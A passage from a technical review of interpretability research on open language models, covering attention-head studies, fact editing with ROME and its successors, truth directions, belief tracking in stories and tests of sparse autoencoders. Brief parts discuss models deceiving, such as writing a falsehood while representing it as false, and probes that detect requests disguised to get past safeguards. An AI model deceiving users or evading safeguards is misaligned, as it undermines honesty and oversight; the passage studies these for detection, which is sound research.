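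Todd and colleagues extracted new vectors for each model, so their results show that the method and the general phenomenon transfer, but not whether a vector from one model would work in another. The method and the phenomenon both held up in Llama 2 70B, one of the largest open models at the time.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples

The discovery of function vectors gave researchers a second possible explanation of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared it with induction in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked each model's attention heads twice, once by how strongly each head attends in the induction pattern and once by Todd and colleagues' function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Even so,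 heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other.

This overlap in behaviour can mislead researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell, as it had in earlier studies, including Bansal and colleagues' study of a 66-billion-parameter model. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablation but spared any induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy this time fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

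The gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head had similar effects, so a researcher who studied only that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

The results also depended on the definition of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed as models grew. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Induction heads help a model use a long text, but that does not make them the main source of few-shot learning.

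The comparison is somewhat uneven because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot answers, but induction heads for where they attend in random text. The function-vector heads were therefore more likely to matter for few-shot tasks. They reduced this problem by choosing the heads on some tasks and testing them on others. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same ranking for few-shot tasks in a standard model, a model that gained layers during training, and one that runs some layers repeatedly. Induction heads mattered more in the last two than in the standard model.

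In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, though some function-vector heads never went through an induction stage.

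### Copying words and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of induction head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as described above. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens. When a model is about to repeat "waxwing", which may be split into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token head attends to the token it will copy next, while a concept head attends to the end of the word, where models tend to store its meaning.

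The team looked for concept heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B by patching one head at a time and checking whether this raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had produced the first. There was little overlap between the top heads of each type.

Removing token heads stopped Llama 2 7B from copying lists of nonsense tokens but left translation intact. When concept heads were removed instead, the model got worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. It could still copy ordinary English words after losing either type, because it could use the other. With 32 token heads disabled, models began to paraphrase. For example, when asked to repeat a Python loop, Llama 3 8B wrote a shorter equivalent. The two Llama models and OLMo gave similar results, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear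 in Pythia.

Another experiment separates concept heads from function-vector heads. Feucht and colleagues took activations from a prompt that asked Llama 2 7B to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and patched them into one that asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Patching the concept heads made the model answer with the Chinese word for "child". Patching the function-vector heads changed the answer's language but not its meaning. The separation is incomplete, because in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

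This makes it harder to trace "the induction head" from small models to large ones. A test with random tokens mainly finds heads that copy tokens literally, and it can miss heads that a model uses for meaning.

### Architecture and the size of a circuit

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a model's type of attention predicts the concentration of its circuits better than its size does. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which each head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

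Venkatesh disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage. He tested the models on identifying indirect objects, induction and factual recall. For factual recall, he used two sets of facts, one with the facts each model knew and one with only the facts that all three models in the family knew.

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts, own set | Facts, shared set |
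|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads. Most deployed frontier models use this or a similar design, so they might be easier to analyse than researchers expect.

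However, the counts are not directly comparable, because ablating one set of shared values in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven query heads, while each ablation in Pythia disables one. On the indirect object task, Pythia's two to five heads are therefore fewer than a single ablation disables in Qwen2.5. For induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5 7B could disable up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia 6.9B. Most of the gaps on factual recall are too large to explain this way, since all but one of Pythia's counts are between 36 and 135.

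In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for factual recall are in the first layer (layer 0). Every later layer depends on that layer's output, so removing part of it may disrupt the processing of any text. In both models, the top heads for indirect objects and for facts belong to the same group, as one would expect if the ablation did general damage. Venkatesh found that disabling a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but this does not show that the first-layer heads are specific to these tasks. A better check would be to measure how well the models predict ordinary text with the first-layer heads disabled.

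In other models too, a head can be important for a task without doing anything specific to it. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that in a four-layer model, all the first-layer heads became critical during training because they read the input tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in the circuits for all six tasks it tested. One was an attention sink, a head that sends most of its attention to a token with little relevant content.

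Venkatesh's results are also inconsistent. The text gives eight as the number of ablations needed to break factual recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B, but the table and another passage give one. This discrepancy casts doubt on the sudden change Venkatesh describes between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, from several heads to a single bottleneck. However, disabling attention in the first layer reduced accuracy by only 36% in the smallest model, compared with 97% and 93% in the others, so the location of the critical heads may change with size even if their number does not.

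The finding that Pythia 160M has no measurable induction circuit is also doubtful. The model's predictions on Venkatesh's test were far worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem with the test. Tigges and colleagues also found working induction heads in the same model.

Even with perfect measurements, the comparison could not isolate the effect of attention design because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The study also tested factual recall differently, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 questions to answer. A fair test would require training models that differ only in their type of attention. Until then, the results are a reason to compare several architectures, but weak evidence that grouped-query attention makes large models easier to understand.

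## Facts, truth and beliefs inside larger open models

The circuits in the previous section mostly work on information already in the prompt. University researchers have also studied how models recall facts from training, whether they represent a statement as true, and how they track what a character in a story knows. They studied models with about 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

### Causal tracing

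When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the fact must come from its parameters, because the prompt doesn't contain it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) retrieves such facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", restore one activation from the normal run, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

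Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve information about a subject as the model processes the end of the name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

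This result depends partly on the noise. Zhang and Nanda saw hardly any peak in the same layers when they swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise.

### Rewriting a fact

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts by editing one MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they proceed in three steps:

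1. They record the vector that enters W at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several texts that end with the name. This is the key, k*.
2. They search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". This is the value, v*.
3. They replace W with a new matrix that turns k* into v*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

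The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that the layer usually receives. Including it reduces the edit's effect on other memories.

A small invented example shows how an edit can still affect other facts. Suppose vectors have two entries, C is the identity matrix (so it has no effect), and k* is (1, 0). If W turns k* into (3, 0) and the new value is (1, 4), the edit adds (−2, 4) to the output for k*. It adds nothing to the output for the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to k*. But if another fact has the key (0.6, 0.8), that key overlaps with k*, so its output changes by 0.6 × (−2, 4) = (−1.2, 2.4).

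Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 2,000 false statements in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), making one edit at a time. The new answer became more probable than the original for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer remained more probable 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing. After ordinary training on the new fact, restricted to one layer, the correct answer for these subjects was more probable only 10.3% of the time.

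The edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". But the method does not depend on the transformer design. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same kind of edit to matrices in Mamba, the model without attention heads.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

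Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also shown the largest average effects. They took this as evidence that the model stores facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the match holds for individual facts. If it does, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact being edited.

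Researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME is usually applied in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13).

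These figures make the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures in that layer. Nearly every edit succeeds at the other layers, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

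Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it normally stores the fact. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, but Hase and colleagues warn that it might not hold in models larger than GPT-J.

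### Side effects of thousands of edits

ROME was intended as a research tool for editing one fact at a time. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts. But unintended changes add up, and after enough edits the model may forget other facts or stop writing coherent text.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, addressed this by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the matrix. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀, then build a projection P that removes the part of an edit Δ that would act on those keys:

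(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the two-entry example, suppose the edit must preserve the model's output for the key (0.6, 0.8). The edit can then depend only on a key's component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). The key (1, 0) lies partly along that direction, so the edit can still change its output by the full (−2, 4), but the change to the matrix must be 25% larger. If the edit also had to preserve the output for a second key in a different direction, no edit would be possible in a two-entry space. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but the number of free directions is still limited. AlphaEdit also treats directions that the sampled keys barely use as free, so the protection is approximate.

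After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. AlphaEdit's score for keeping answers about similar subjects unchanged still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the success rates at 2,000 edits but found that the protection did not last. At 5,000 edits, the success rate was between 48% and 50% in all four models they tested, about what choosing randomly between the old and new answers would give. By 10,000 edits it had risen to 98% in GPT-J and 69% in Llama 3 8B, but they could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B also got much worse at telling unsafe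 requests from harmless ones that merely sound unsafe.

AlphaEdit worked well in Qwen2.5 3B but failed in Gemma 2 2B, where the success rate was only 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma's extra normalisation step after each MLP layer rescales the edit, which the method does not account for. AlphaEdit also failed in Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 already gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities, so the test may have been flawed.

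*CrispEdit* takes a different approach. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, protect the model's predictions instead of the outputs of one layer. For a small change d to the parameters, they approximate the damage to general ability as

½ dᵀGd

where G measures how sensitive the model's predictions on ordinary text are to each direction of change. If the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of 0.1 costs 0.5 in the first and only 0.00005 in the second. CrispEdit trains the model on the new facts but removes the sensitive directions from every training step. This leaves more room than AlphaEdit, which also forbids changes to a layer's output that would not affect the model's predictions.

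The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits, as percentages. Here the model had to write the new answer, which is harder than giving it a higher probability than the old one. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | New facts | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
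| MEMIT | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |

CrispEdit also took four minutes, compared with more than seven hours for AlphaEdit. But on another set of facts, when the prompt did not use a question-and-answer format, the model gave the new answer 73.9% of the time after editing with AlphaEdit and 28.4% of the time after editing with CrispEdit.

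CrispEdit still changes MLP layers, but it does not need to find the token or layer where the model recalls a fact, so its success fits Hase and colleagues' finding that editing well does not depend on locating facts precisely. Editing MLP layers works in Llama 3 8B, the largest model in these experiments, at least for a few thousand facts. But the edits are not good evidence that the model recalls facts by the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 XL.

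### Directions for true and false statements

Researchers also want to know whether a model represents a statement as true when someone else wrote it. Earlier probes for truth often failed on new kinds of statement, including ones containing "not", so they may have detected something that only correlates with truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated this in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

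They wrote simple statements on several topics, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and added negated versions. The negations help separate truth from probability. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. They also made a set of texts that were not factual statements and differed only in how probable the last token was.

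Activation patching showed that the activations at the final word of a statement and the full stop after it affect whether the model labels the statement true or false. Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average of these activations for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction, θ, which is the same way a steering vector is computed.

A standard linear probe uses the direction that best separates the two groups. This direction can tilt away from the truth direction when that reduces interference from another feature. The difference between the two groups' averages is less vulnerable to this tilt.

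The results changed with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" clustered by superficial properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The 70-billion-parameter model separated them in the same direction for both. Probes also worked better on new topics in the two larger models, where probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

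Probes trained on the probable and improbable texts did worse than chance on some of the statements, especially when the true answer was the less probable one. The larger models therefore represent something about truth besides how likely a text is.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

To test whether these directions affect the model's output, Marks and Tegmark asked it to label statements about Spanish words as "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added θ to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scored the effect on a scale like the one used for activation patching. A score of 0 means that the shift changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, or labels true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it does false ones. The table shows the effects for directions from different training data.

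| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction from number comparisons had much more effect on statements about Spanish in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, as one would expect if the larger model represents truth more generally. But the direction from cities worked slightly less well in the larger model.

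The last row is a reason for caution, because the direction for probable text also changed many of the model's answers, although it is not a reliable guide to truth. In the statements about Spanish words, the true ones are nearly always the more probable ones (a correlation of 0.95), so this test cannot fully separate truth from probability. A similar intervention on negated statements would separate them better.

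Marks and Tegmark also could not distinguish truth from common belief, since all their statements were uncontroversial. They did not study deception. A model that follows an instruction to answer incorrectly may write that Paris is in Egypt while representing the statement as false. A truth probe might reveal the mismatch, but it can't show whether the model is trying to mislead anyone.

The same general pattern appeared in Llama 2 70B, the largest model tested, more clearly than in the smaller ones. Marks and Tegmark fitted new probes for each model and did not work out how a model determines that a statement is true. Later work by Du and colleagues and by Sadeghi and Becker, described earlier, found that truth directions can survive post-training and partly transfer between companies' models, but those models had at most about 12 billion parameters.

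### What story characters believe

To deceive someone, a model would need to keep track of what that person believes. In a talk that became the essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), Bau suggested that a deeper study of deception would trace how a model forms an intention to create a false belief. Bau's group at Northeastern had already studied one part of this, how models represent other people's beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. They asked what one character believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw the other character fill it.

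They worked mainly with the version of Llama 3 70B that Meta had trained to follow instructions. For the question of what Bob believes the bottle contains, their experiments support this account:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks the order in which things appeared. Bob is the first character, and the bottle is the first object.
2. It copies both labels to the token "beer", which also has its own label as the first drink. These labels are in place by layers 33 to 38.
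3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model also copies their labels to the end of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies at "beer" and retrieves the label "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that label to attend to "beer" again and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each one, the model has already placed two copies of the same label, one next to information it may need and one where it will need that information. Attention then connects the two copies. This suits a model that processes text from left to right, because the question is not yet available while the model processes the story. An induction circuit is simpler, since it copies information about a token only to the token after it.

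### Interventions on the lookbacks

The most telling experiment used two stories. In the first, Bob's beer came first and Carla's coffee second, so the answer to a question about Carla's cup was "coffee". In the second, Carla came first and filled the cup with tea, so the answer was "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the model's run on the first.

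Copying the activation after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if the activation already contained the answer. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions. This happened because the copied activation contained the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. If the activation had contained the word "tea" or Carla's name, the result would have been different.

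Another experiment tested the labels at the drinks themselves. The researchers reversed the order of the two sentences in a story, then swapped the activations at "beer" and "coffee" so that each drink kept its identity but got the other's labels. The model switched to the wrong drink, most consistently in layers 33 to 38.

Some stories also stated that one character could see the other's actions. Changing the activations for that sentence could make the model answer as if Bob had seen Carla, but only in layers 10 to 23. Changing the activations for the question had this effect only after layer 31. In the layers between, the researchers had to change both, which suggests that another lookback connects the question to the sentence about who can see whom. They have only preliminary evidence about what information this lookback retrieves.

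### From 14 billion to 405 billion parameters

Researchers could not have studied this mechanism in the smallest models, because those models could not do the task reliably. When one character could see the other, Llama 3 8B was right 9% of the time, compared with 92% for Llama 3 70B and 97% for Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen2.5 14B reached 91%, so size was not the only factor.

Prakash and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter model on two 80 GB GPUs and used NDIF for the 405-billion-parameter model. They repeated their main experiments on the 405-billion-parameter model and on Qwen2.5 14B, with 80 pairs of stories per experiment, and found the same pattern of lookbacks in both. So the mechanism itself held at 405 billion parameters, along with the method and the general phenomenon. Few other circuits have comparable evidence from such a large model, and university researchers could collect it through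 NDIF without owning the hardware.

The evidence from the largest model is somewhat less detailed. In Llama 3 70B, the team also found small sets of directions that carry the labels and changed only those. They lacked the computing power to do this in the 405-billion-parameter model, so they replaced whole activation vectors, which may also contain other information. They also ran that model with its parameters rounded to one byte each.

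It is also debatable how much of this mechanism is specific to beliefs. When the characters cannot see each other, the model can answer by finding which drink goes with a particular character and container. The same lookbacks might work equally well for a question about who owns which car. The stories in which one character can see the other are closer to a test of beliefs, but the prompt states who can see whom and gives the rules for answering.

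On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama 3 70B showed similar lookbacks in similar layers. But the directions that carried the labels were substantially different, so an intervention built for the simple stories might not work on BigToM. In stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, Qwen2.5 14B used the same mechanism when the characters could not see each other, but none of the three models could reliably answer when the characters could see each other.

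## Sparse autoencoders and how universities have tested them

Marks and Tegmark decided in advance to look for a direction for truth, and they found one. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a concept first. They train the autoencoder on a model's activations without labels, and it produces thousands or millions of candidate features, which they then try to name. The method spread quickly after 2023, and in 2025 several groups began to check whether it does better than simpler tools.

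### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations, z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The decoder matrix holds one direction for each feature. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a fixed offset. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give this loss for a widely used set of autoencoders:

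loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each. Some versions penalise the total size of the feature activations instead.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all offsets are zero. For x = (1.3, 1.5), the encoder's raw values are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. If σ sets values below 1.8 to zero, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58). The squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. The first two features together would rebuild x exactly, but their loss would be 0.2, so training favours the single feature. If λ were 0.01, the loss would be 0.03 for the single feature and 0.02 for the pair, so training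 would favour the pair.

The features therefore depend partly on a sparsity penalty that the researcher sets. This penalty also causes a known fault called absorption. If one feature represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "short", using both adds twice the penalty of using one. The autoencoder may then build the first letter into the "short" feature, so that the general feature does not activate on "short" even though it should.

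To steer with an autoencoder, researchers fix one feature at a chosen value α and leave everything else alone, including the part of x that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. This changes the activation to

x + (α − z_f) d_f

where z_f is the feature's normal activation and d_f its direction. It is the same operation as ordinary steering, except that the direction comes from the dictionary and not from a comparison of labelled prompts.

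### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two groups popularised the method for language models in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Anthropic's researchers used a single-layer transformer. In May 2024 Anthropic reported autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed commercial model that was then the middle of three in its range. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

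The method had moved from toy models to a large commercial one in under a year, although each model needed a newly trained autoencoder. Academics could not examine Claude, so they mostly relied on two free collections of autoencoders: Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the academic tests below use one of these, so they cover models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

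### Sparse feature circuits

The circuits in earlier sections consist of attention heads and MLP layers, each of which may do several jobs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues, from a team that included Northeastern, MIT and the Technion, built circuits from autoencoder features instead. They began with pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which need "are" and "is". The method works in these steps:

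1. Autoencoders split the activations at many points in the model into features.
2. Gradients estimate how much each feature contributes to the difference between the logits of the two verbs.
3. The researchers keep the features with the largest effects, along with the strongest connections between them.
4. They set everything else to its average value and check whether the model still prefers the right verb.

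They then used the method to repair a classifier. It had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers read through the features in its circuit and removed those they judged to be about gender. On balanced data, its accuracy at identifying the profession rose from about 60% to almost 90%, and they needed no balanced examples for the repair. An ordinary probe could not have helped in the same way, because gender and profession always matched in the training data.

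The main classifier ran on Pythia 70M, and a person had to recognise the unwanted features by reading examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) count this among the few cases where autoencoders helped with a practical task. They note that each case covers only a single example and that the baselines vary in rigour.

### AxBench and steering

In *AxBench*, a Stanford-led team (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with other methods on a larger scale. They tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and whether it could make a model write about it. They used the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two layers from each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

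For the methods that learn from examples, GPT-4o mini wrote responses containing each concept, and the team paired them with ordinary responses to make 144 training examples. The detection test also included decoys, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

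3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. One that reads perfectly but never mentions the concept gets 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, averaging about 0.9. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, scored about 0.6, and the autoencoders scored less than 0.2. Even the simplest kind of steering vector, the difference between two averages, steered better than the autoencoders and was among the best methods at detection.

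Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison with prompting is a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. The comparison with the difference between averages is fairer, because both methods add a single direction to the same activations. The autoencoder's lower score must therefore come from either a poor direction or a wrong label.

### 113 probing tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues, mostly at MIT, asked whether autoencoder features make better probes. They reasoned that if features match real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should need less data and be harder to fool. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the main tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

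For each task, the team found the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a linear probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They used separate validation data to choose a method for each task, once with the autoencoder probes available and once without, and compared the final test scores. Choosing by test score would have favoured the side with more methods. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach because it tests whether adding autoencoder probes to the existing methods improves the results.

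With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered the average final score. The team then made the tasks harder by reducing the training set to as few as two examples or making one class as rare as 5%. Autoencoder probes were then selected for up to 40 tasks, but the average score still did not improve. They also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the team flipped some of the training labels.

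The last setting changed the test inputs, for example by translating them into another language. The autoencoder probes often generalised worse than logistic regression, which is surprising because their features are supposed to capture the underlying concept. This was partly because some probes used irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room" included a feature for materials used in scientific experiments. Removing such features slightly improved two of the three probes the team examined.

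The team also tried uses that Anthropic's researchers had suggested, such as finding mistakes in a dataset. Autoencoders found the mistakes, but so did simpler methods once the team looked for suitable ones.

### Random networks and different seeds

These results concern usefulness. Another line of criticism is about whether the features belong to the model at all.

Since nobody can examine millions of features by hand, researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature from texts that activate it, then score the description on how well it predicts the feature's activity on new texts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose parameters they had set at random. The random copies had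 learned nothing from text, but their features often received similar scores.

A random network still carries information about which token it is processing, so a feature that responds only to "dog" is easy to describe and predict. The finding means that a high average score is no evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, though the features of trained models may still be meaningful.

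In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI trained autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds. For one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only around 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. An older design that penalises the size of feature activations was more stable across seeds than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active.

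This may be because the model has far more features than one autoencoder can hold, so each run finds a different sample of real ones. Or there may be many equally good ways to divide up the activations, and the seed determines which one the autoencoder learns. Either way, a feature missing from a single autoencoder could still be present in the model. This also makes it harder to compare models, because finding a feature in a small model but not in a large one may only reflect the seed.

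### Google DeepMind's retreat and the replies

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, so its negative results were influential. In March 2025 its interpretability team described an attempt to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes detected them almost perfectly, even when the training data contained no requests of that kind. Probes built from autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team said it would give basic research on autoencoders lower priority, but it did not abandon them. In December 2025 the company released Gemma Scope 2, which includes autoencoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

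Some researchers replied that the tests had used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that push the model to write about it. A feature can respond to a concept without affecting the output in this way, and the usual labels describe only what a feature responds to. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold.

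Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, replaced the features' labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features whose activity on the posts matched a tag and kept the 50 best matches that also affected the output. They chose a steering strength for each feature separately, whereas AxBench had used one for all. On Gemma 2 9B, features for several of the forums then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still worked better.

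This shows that some features have the effects their labels describe, which the original test had put in doubt. But AxBench starts with a concept and needs a feature for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the features and keep the ones that best match a tag. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may therefore still find no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags were also simpler than AxBench's labels, and prompting scored higher with them too. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

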